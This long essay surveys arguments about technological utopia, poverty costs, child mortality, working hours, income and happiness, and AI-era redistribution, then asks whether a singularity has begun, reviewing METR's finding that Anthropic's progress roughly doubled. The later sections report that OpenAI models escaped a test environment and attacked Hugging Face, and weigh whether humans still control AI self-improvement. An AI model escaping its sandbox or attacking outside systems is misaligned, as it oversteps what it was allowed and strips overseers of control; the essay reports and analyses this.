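The philosopher Kohei Saito takes the bleakest view in *Techno-Capitalism and the Perfect Dictatorship*. Marx expected technology developed under capitalism to lead to a socialist future, but Saito thinks it now leads away from one. The owners of digital platforms make their money from data and rent, which is income from controlling something others need, so wealth concentrates while productivity in rich countries grows slowly. He also fears for politics, because algorithms that learn what people want can also steer those wants, and citizens who still feel free would have nothing obvious to rebel against.

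The slow productivity growth is real, and Nordhaus found it in American figures up to 2014. But Saito's short essay offers no data, and it leaves out the largest improvement of the period, the fall in extreme poverty. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, mainly because of growth in East and South Asia. Much of that growth came from adopting technology that richer countries already had. Saito's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about who will own AI than as an assessment of whether technology helps the poor.

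Chandler and Veeraraghavan, in *Messy Utopias*, complain that automation often hides work instead of removing it. For example, someone in Washington who orders a meal by phone relies on a courier whom the company classifies as an independent contractor. The two professors blame the ideology that shapes technology, and want people to build it with different priorities and under different rules. Robots might one day do the courier's job, but then the courier would need another income.

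Sand takes such criticism seriously but still defends technological utopias on modest grounds. Political philosophers usually look for justice in institutions or in how individuals behave, and he thinks they should consider technology too. Suppose a blind person can't read their post. The state could pay for a reader, a neighbour could volunteer, or an engineer could invent a cheap device that reads aloud. All three reduce the same disadvantage, so technology and justice don't always conflict, although the device helps only people who can get one.

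### A rich, free future that falls short

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect a technology explosion, but in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) they argue that a future could be rich, peaceful and free and still miss most of what matters.

They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve. They define "half as good" using a gamble, so a future falls below half if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

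Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live as they please, without war or needless suffering, on an Earth whose nature has recovered. They list flaws that its inhabitants might never notice. The inhabitants might own digital minds as property, although those minds can be harmed. They might fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge. Whether that would be a triumph or a disaster depends on whether only experience matters. The population might also be far too small, if more good lives are better.

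A toy model shows how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.74 on all five factors is worth 0.74⁵, or about 0.22. One that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has the same average score but is worth only about 0.07. If every score is equally likely, each factor averages 0.5, so each added factor halves the future's expected value, which is about 0.03 with five factors.

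The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that no future in this model can be worse than nothing, though such futures are easy to imagine. Allowing for them would make success harder still. The assumption of independence, however, makes success look harder than it is, because a society careful enough to treat digital minds well would probably think carefully about other questions too.

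The conclusion also depends on an unusual way of measuring how good a future is. Forethought accepts that, on its view, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best kind of future and extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would reject this measure rather than take the gamble. Common-sense utopia, with no deprivation and plenty for everyone, would plainly be far better than today. The argument shows that abundance may fall far short of the best future, which is a much higher standard than improving on today.

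Its most practical point is that greater wealth has not led rich societies today to stop keeping tens of billions of farm animals in misery each year, even though they could afford to.

### The price of ending extreme poverty

About one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The Bank reports that progress has stalled, and it projects that more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than now unless incomes per person grow faster. Its economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler writes that more than half of the world's poor live in places where poverty isn't falling, and he names conflict and bad government among the obstacles.

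The simplest estimate of the cost of lifting everyone over the poverty line is the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall short of it. The gap is only 0.08% of world output. But no government could give each person exactly what they lack, because household surveys reach at most one person in 10,000 and officials don't know how much everyone else lives on.

In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) worked out what a government could do with the information it might realistically have. Using surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor, they trained a statistical model to predict a household's living standard from things an official can check, such as the materials of the house. The model was then used to set a payment for each household, with the aim of reducing the poverty rate to 1% at the lowest cost.

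| Item | Cost per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the poverty gap with perfect information | about $86 billion | 0.08% |
| Payments that reduce extreme poverty to 1% of the world's people | $304 billion | 0.28% |
| Foreign aid from rich countries in 2023 | $223 billion | 0.21% |
| World spending on alcoholic drinks | $2.4 trillion | 2.2% |

The surveys already reflect the effects of existing aid, so the $304 billion would have to come on top of it, more than doubling total aid. Sahoo and colleagues found almost the same share, roughly 0.3%, in an earlier version that covered only 23 countries.

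The estimate uses an older, lower poverty line of $2.15. Using the current line raises the cost by 64% in the 34 countries studied. If the same increase applied everywhere, the total would be about $500 billion, still under half a percent of world output. Even then, about 80 million people would remain poor, and the last of them would be the most expensive to find. The money would have to come largely from abroad, because the payments would equal 16% of national output in the average country studied.

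Better technology could lower the cost of the payments. In the 34 countries, they cost four times as much as they would if officials knew everyone's living standard, so perfect information would save at most three-quarters. In a test in Togo, adding satellite images to household data cut the cost by only 6%. Economic growth would also lower the cost, but one set of forecasts implies a fall of only 17% between 2023 and 2030.

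A good society still lacks the decision to pay for it. In a 2026 poll, 73.5% of people in nine rich countries said they would support giving 0.5% of national output to poor countries' governments, but aid has fallen sharply since 2023.

### Deaths that medicine already knows how to prevent

About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) attributes most of these deaths to causes that vaccines, skilled care at birth and other cheap, proven measures can prevent.

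UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) projects that 27.3 million young children will die before 2030 on current trends, but that 9.9 million would if every country had the average death rates of high-income countries. Preventing the other 17.4 million deaths, 64% of the expected total, would take no medical discovery.

Preventing child deaths would take more than cheap medicine, though. Premature birth causes 18% of deaths under five, and rich countries keep premature babies alive with intensive care, trained nurses and reliable electricity. Countries affected by conflict and weak government have a quarter of the world's births but half of its under-five deaths, so conflict and weak government account for much of the missing care.

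UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the United Nations group that produces the estimates, goes a little too far in stating that the tools to end these deaths already exist. Children still die in rich countries, some of them from birth defects that doctors can't repair. In parts of Africa, malaria is becoming resistant to drugs, so people need new tools just to maintain the progress they have made. An invention can also make distribution easier, as a single-dose malaria vaccine would.

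The best estimates for people of all ages come from the Global Burden of Disease study. It counts disability-adjusted life-years, each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, injury or early death. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) puts the total for 2023 at 2.80 billion and attributes 1.27 billion of them, about 45%, to 88 risks that can in principle be changed, including high blood pressure, dirty air and smoking.

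The 45% figure is only a rough guide to how much ill health existing means could prevent. It could be too high because some risks are modifiable only in principle. Excess weight was on such lists long before doctors had a drug that reliably reduced it, and the new weight-loss drugs have made only part of that burden treatable. The figure could also be too low, because surgery and antibiotics cure many conditions that none of the 88 risks explains.

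The type of disease is a better guide to where new science is needed. Infections, malnutrition and the dangers of birth account for 24% of the burden, and rich countries have already eliminated most of theirs. The age-adjusted rate for this group fell by 26% between 2010 and 2023. Non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and depression make up 64%, and their rate fell by only 4%. People could avoid some of these by smoking less or taking blood pressure pills. But nobody can yet cure Alzheimer's disease or most cancers that have spread, and changing that will require research, which can move only as fast as clinical trials allow. Between 2010 and 2023, the rate of anxiety disorders rose by 63% and the rate of depression by 26%, even as the world became richer.

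### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Two possible aims are to end deprivation and to free people from compulsory work. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted both. He thought people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich within a hundred years, if they avoided major wars and a large rise in population. They would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mainly out of habit.

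The world met neither of his conditions, but he was right about income. People in Britain and the United States are now roughly four to six times as rich as in 1930. Working hours, however, have fallen much less than he predicted. The average American worker worked about 2,300 hours a year in 1929 and works about 1,800 now. In Germany the figure fell from about 2,100 to 1,340. The fifteen-hour week he predicted would be 750 hours over a fifty-week year. If each country's hours kept falling at their average percentage rate since 1929, Germany would reach that level in about 120 years and the United States in more than 300.

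These figures leave out the free time people have gained by starting work later in life and spending longer in retirement. They also leave out changes in who works. The economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis found in 2009 that Americans of prime working age did about as much paid work as in 1900, because women's hours had risen as much as men's had fallen.

Economists have offered several explanations for Keynes's mistake. One is that he noticed but may have underrated the wants that people can satisfy only by being ahead of others. If every family works longer to afford a house on the best street, the price goes up and the same number of families live there. A second explanation is that workers give up more pay for each hour off as wages rise. A third is that many people like their jobs.

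Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, thinks working hours didn't fall as far as Keynes predicted mainly because of how income was distributed. Average income rose as Keynes expected, but the typical American family's income rose much more slowly, so most people never had the choice he imagined. Others point to institutions. Edward Prescott attributed the gap between American and European working hours to taxes on work, while Alberto Alesina and two colleagues gave more weight to unions and labour law.

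The best evidence that free time depends on more than technology is the gap in working hours between Germany and the United States. Germans have much the same technology as Americans but work about a quarter fewer hours, although hours in the two countries were similar around 1970. Higher wages make time off cost more in lost pay in both countries, so they don't easily explain the gap, and it is hard to see why Americans would have come to enjoy work so much more. Taxes, unions, law and the distribution of pay differ in ways consistent with the gap. A society that wants more free time apparently has to arrange for it, since another century of inventions won't provide it automatically.

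### Does more income make people more satisfied?

In 1974, the American economist Richard Easterlin questioned whether economic growth makes people happier. He found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness in the United States had not risen between 1946 and 1970, although incomes had. He suggested that people judge their income by comparing it with their neighbours', in which case raising everyone's income together would do little to make them happier.

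Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with surveys from many more countries. They compared rich and poor people within a country, rich and poor countries, and the same country over time. In most of these comparisons, satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income at a similar rate, usually about 0.35 standard deviations per unit, so a doubling of income goes with a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They found no level of income at which the gains stopped.

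Easterlin and his colleagues responded in 2010 with data from 37 countries, each followed for at least twelve years. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers in booms, but they found no link between a country's long-run economic growth and its long-run trend in happiness.

Part of this dispute is about whether surveys can detect the effect of growth. On Stevenson and Wolfers's estimate, twenty years of growth at 2% a year should raise satisfaction by only 0.14 standard deviations, and a small change in a survey's wording could hide that. But the United States is hard for them to explain, because Americans became much richer over several decades without reporting more happiness. They suggested that unequal growth might be part of the reason.

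Researchers have also disagreed about whether higher income improves how people feel from moment to moment. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021, using an app that asked more than 33,000 working adults at random moments how they felt. Kahneman and Killingsworth published a joint reanalysis of the data in 2023, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They found that happiness levelled off above about $100,000 only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and kept rising among everyone else.

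The effect was small, however. On a 100-point scale, typical happiness was about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Income doubles four times over that range, so each doubling was associated with slightly more than one point. The three researchers noted that a fourfold difference in income matters about as much as the difference between a weekday and a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

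These are correlations, and being cheerful may help people earn more. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn avoided that problem in an experiment published in 2022. They gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each and compared them with people who received nothing. The money made recipients happier, and the gain was about three times as large in the poorer countries as in the richer ones.

If satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, the benefit of extra money depends heavily on who receives it. An extra $1,000 a year doubles the income of someone living on $1,000, but it raises a $100,000 income by only 1%, which adds about a seventieth as much satisfaction. Growth from AI could therefore do a great deal for the poor and little for people who are comfortable.

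AI might also weaken the link between spending and well-being. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) points out that a system that recommends and persuades can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Sales would then rise without anyone being better off. Ruan proposes judging progress by people's lasting ability to live well, but doesn't yet offer a formula for measuring it.

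### Who gets paid when machines do the work

All this assumes that people still have an income. For most adults that means wages, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain how wages could lose their importance. They describe production as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output and K is physical capital, including chips and robots. H is human thinking, which together with AI directs the machines. Production needs both machines and direction, so whichever is scarcer earns most of the income.

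As long as some essential tasks need people, human thinking stays scarce. Workers move to those tasks, and their pay rises with output. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful because software is easy to copy, and chips and robots become the scarce input. The shares of income going to labour and AI software then both fall towards zero, and the owners of hardware collect nearly all income.

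Workers' pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers get 60. If output rises tenfold and labour's share drops from 60% to 6%, workers still get 60. Their pay would double if the share were 12% and halve if it were 3%. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages soared although nearly all income went to capital. But once a machine can do someone's whole job, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than the machine costs, and that cost keeps falling.

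Ownership is far more concentrated than earnings. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If income came almost entirely from capital, it would be divided about as unequally as capital is.

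Growiec and colleagues compare the schemes economists have proposed. For each tax scheme, they assume the state pays the revenue out equally to everyone.

| Scheme | How it works | Effect if AI replaces nearly all labour |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives a stake in companies that they can't sell | Spreads both ownership and income |
| Basic income from capital taxes | The state taxes income from machines and buildings | Spreads income but leaves ownership concentrated |
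| Permits for chips and robots | Companies buy permits before they build | Much like a capital tax, but harder to evade |
| Taxes on land and energy | The state taxes things that AI needs and that can't easily move abroad | Probably similar to a capital tax, but less certain |
| Consumption tax | Buyers pay when they spend | Reduces inequality less than a capital tax |
| Token tax | AI companies or users pay for each unit of AI use | Fades as software's share of income shrinks |

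They favour universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes and rising with capital income. A fixed payment would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. Other work they survey recommends consumption taxes during the transition, because those discourage investment less.

On paper, a rich enough economy could easily support everyone. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 and capital earned 95% of it, a 20% tax on that income would raise 190. Everyone could receive nearly twice the old average income while owners kept 80% of their capital income. But this calculation leaves out how people would respond to the tax, and owners would try to move their capital to countries without one. It also assumes that AI stays under human control and that governments keep paying citizens whose work they no longer need, which the argument about gradual disempowerment gives some reason to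 doubt.

Differences between countries may be the hardest part. Workers in a country with no chip factories or AI companies of its own could lose their wages while the profits went abroad, where their government can't tax them. Most of the extremely poor live in such countries, and a generous dividend for Americans would do nothing for them.

### Meaning without paid work

People with a guaranteed income would still have to fill their days, and John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, thinks they could do it well. In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia* he defines work as activity that people do for economic reward. He argues that for most people it is bad and getting worse, because employers control much of their lives, jobs are becoming less secure, and work leaves little time for anything else. He would welcome machines taking it over.

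Danaher worries more about what else machines might take over. People find meaning in making a difference, for example by discovering something or solving a problem that matters to others. If AI does these things better, people no longer make a difference and become passive recipients of its benefits. One response is a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines to keep up. Danaher considers this risky and likely to preserve the competition that makes work bad. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games in a very broad sense.

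Danaher takes the idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Climbers, for example, choose to climb many summits they could reach by helicopter. Although the goal is arbitrary, the climb involves real skill, friendship and courage. Chess supports Danaher's case, since millions of people still play it even though computers have beaten the best humans for decades.

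Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog provided material for a reply three years before his book appeared. They argued in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* that work offers excellence, community, recognition and the chance to contribute to society. Games can supply the first three, but they offer little chance to contribute, because nobody needs a climber to reach the summit. Ruan adds a structure for the day, an identity and bargaining power to the list, and wants institutions that replace each of them.

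Evidence from unemployment supports the reply less than it first appears to. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before. But they had also lost their income. A 2014 German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb better separates the effects of free time and lost income. It followed long-term unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their satisfaction rose clearly, although their income and daily life changed little. Failing to do what others expected of someone their age seems to have been what hurt them.

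That is encouraging for Danaher, because expectations would change if hardly anyone had a job. It doesn't fully answer the point about contribution, since retired people have usually contributed already. But people can contribute without being paid. They could still raise children and look after one another for as long as they prefer each other's company, even if a machine could do it adequately.

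### What each standard needs

Ending severe deprivation depends mostly on distribution. Spending half a percent of world output a year would remove most extreme poverty, and care that rich countries already provide would prevent nearly two-thirds of young children's deaths. AI could make both cheaper, and growth would eventually reduce the amount needed. But where war or a failing government keeps money and nurses from reaching people, better medicine may not reach them either.

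General abundance needs both technology and distribution. World output was about $107 trillion in 2023, or roughly $13,000 a person. Sharing it equally would end poverty but leave everyone far below the US figure of roughly $82,000 a person, even allowing for lower prices in poor countries. Poor countries therefore need growth, much of which could come from technology that already exists. Long, healthy lives also need new science, above all for cancer, dementia and mental illness. In rich countries, shorter hours already depend more on pay, taxes and labour law than on invention. If AI replaces most labour, distribution will matter even more, because nearly everyone's living standard will depend on who owns the machines.

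Reaching a posthuman condition would at first depend almost entirely on invention, because redistributing today's wealth would not end ageing or put a mind on a computer. If someone found a treatment for ageing, distribution would matter more than it ever has, because those who could afford the treatment might live for centuries while others still died at eighty.

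## Whether the singularity has already begun

Most people who argue over whether a good future needs a singularity assume that one hasn't begun. Several heads of AI companies say it has. If they are right, it is too late to choose to avoid one, and the case for gradual progress assumes conditions that no longer exist.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis claim

Altman took this position in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, but he noted that life was still ordinary. People still died of disease, and most did not talk to AI all day. He called AI developers' use of AI in their own work a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, and he expected progress to follow one smooth curve.

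*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explains Altman's event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman borrowed the image from Vinge's school, but his essay is full of predictions, so he dropped the school's idea that what lies past the horizon is unpredictable.

Altman went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that listed the attack among recent advances.

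Hassabis has been more careful. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that it has begun but is some way from complete. The same article defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. By that definition it has very probably happened, but the definition covers only one of the four claims that people usually mean by the word.

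| Claim | Vinge, 1993 | Altman, 2025–26 | Musk, 2026 | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines become more intelligent than people | Yes | Yes, and in many ways they already are | Yes, "at many things" | Close, but still ahead |
| Each improvement helps produce the next | Yes | Yes, in an early form | Not stated | Not stated |
| Change becomes extremely fast | Yes | No, it comes gradually | Not stated | Not stated |
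| Nobody can predict what follows | Yes | No, he expects it to be "hugely positive" | Not stated | Not stated |

Altman's version keeps the parts of Vinge's idea that sound like progress and leaves out those that worried Vinge. It is also hard to refute. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation can begin while daily life seems normal, people can treat each new AI capability as another sign of it.

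### Frozen weights and better successors

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied to Altman within a week in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Their main argument is that today's AI can't make itself smarter. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. To get a smarter model, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

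All of this is true, but it doesn't answer Good's argument, which was about machines that design other machines. Suppose model A writes the training code for model B, generates much of the data and chooses which experiments to run. If B is better than A at this work, B can do the same for C, and the process Good described is under way, even though A's weights never change.

Riemer and Peter have a stronger point when they say that people still start and run the process behind every such improvement. Axios agrees that people choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. This rules out fully autonomous improvement for now, but not self-sustaining acceleration, since the same thousand researchers could supervise every generation of AI while each generation took less time to arrive than the last.

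Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass". People learn through living bodies with needs of their own, while AI has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and still fails at things any child can do. They conclude that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats intelligence as one quantity, as Chalmers did for the sake of argument. But Good's feedback requires AI to surpass people only at designing AI, and people can test that without deciding who is more intelligent overall.

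Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is useful for judging whether people have lost control, but it is too strict for identifying an intelligence explosion. A system that only followed instructions could still build a better successor if told to.

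### Better than people at mathematics, worse at judgement

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI surpassing people. By August 2026, an OpenAI model called Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, Axios reports. In September, about 10,000 of the company's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. Credit for the method is in dispute. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

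No human mathematician has had a year like that, so it is reasonable to call AI superhuman in mathematics, though it still fails often. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about one in eleven.

AI does much worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which include some tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical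 arguments. The test-design task matters more for a singularity, because deciding what to measure is a large part of AI research.

Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does there. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI reported from its own work and 41 times what Google reported, and the gap was growing. Naam takes this as proof that the charts are wrong, but they may be right about a different kind of task, since projects inside a company often lack the clear instructions that come with benchmark problems. Either way, an AI system can't be trusted with a week of research just because it can handle a week of benchmark work.

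### How fast Anthropic is improving

The best evidence on feedback comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

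METR mainly measured Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

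METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. The pace is now 1.9 times its old level, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

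Instead of 1.9, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI has raised the pace by only about a third. METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

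In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make that harder to believe, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can't examine those models or see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

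The choice of scale is a deeper problem, as it is with chess ratings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has points that all represent the same amount of ability, so "twice as fast" has no exact meaning. METR's comparison of Anthropic with the company's own past on one scale is about the best anyone can do, but the objection still applies.

In a public report in August, Anthropic had made the more modest claim that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR said publicly that the August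 report had understated the acceleration.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. Anthropic crosses it when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes from METR's findings that it has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Crossing the threshold doesn't amount to a singularity, since a company could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed for decades.

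Other evidence of feedback is weaker. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, but some of his colleagues disagree. His inference depends on the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted AI tools produced far more code but only 30% more finished releases, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

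### One jump or many

If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should keep getting faster. One doubling of the pace can't show that by itself.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an anonymous author's forum page, proposed a more mundane explanation after METR's report came out. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credits coding agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company therefore sped up once, which is different from the whole industry speeding up twice, to four times its old pace. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning later than OpenAI did.

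METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. But it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, based on interviews and internal data. The forum post relied only on public scores, so METR's view deserves more weight, though readers can't check its evidence.

Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately trained their models for. The same acceleration may not have happened in other areas.

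### Task lengths and pretraining loss

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has grown from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If that continued until November 2027, the horizon would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

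This is extremely fast, but a constant doubling time means exponential rather than hyperbolic growth. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of about four months for METR's earlier plot, so it has shortened by roughly a tenth. METR also added harder tasks in between, which might explain such a small change.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

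The most dramatic figure of the year is about pretraining loss. As a language model reads, it gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that always gives it 0.7 has a loss of 0.36.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a year at the old rate would raise a typical probability from 0.60 to about 0.61, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 0.70.

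Much of that ratio comes from slow progress in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training that loss doesn't measure. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary human research then produced its gains all at once in a model finished around March 2026. The user considers this the default explanation. Ord suggests that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts that.

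Broader measures don't show a sevenfold change either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why the loss figures break from their old trend when two capability indexes do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. A model with a poor loss can make up for it by reasoning longer. The sudden fall in loss is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved, but weak evidence that its models' capabilities are growing seven times as fast.

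### Discoveries and the economy

A singularity should also show up outside the AI companies. METR's *Notes* include an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because a company can't train its models on an answer that nobody has. But August was too early to settle the question for mathematics, because most of the year's famous results came later. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day in October, which nobody would have predicted from any plausible trend in human research. A similar rush of results in medicine or engineering would be stronger evidence of a general change.

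The economy shows very little sign of a singularity so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. An economy growing by 2% a year adds that much in less than four months. Nordhaus set the threshold for an economic singularity at growth of 20% a year.

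Even the 0.6% comes from spending on AI and spending by richer shareholders, and would be there if nobody had yet found a use for the data centres. AI's effects on other industries should appear in productivity, where Furman calls the signs of gains "debatable and not large". These figures show that AI has not yet transformed the world, but since new technologies take years to spread, progress inside the laboratories could still be accelerating rapidly.

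### Surprise and control

Vinge expected the old models of the world to fail, and some forecasts have failed this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

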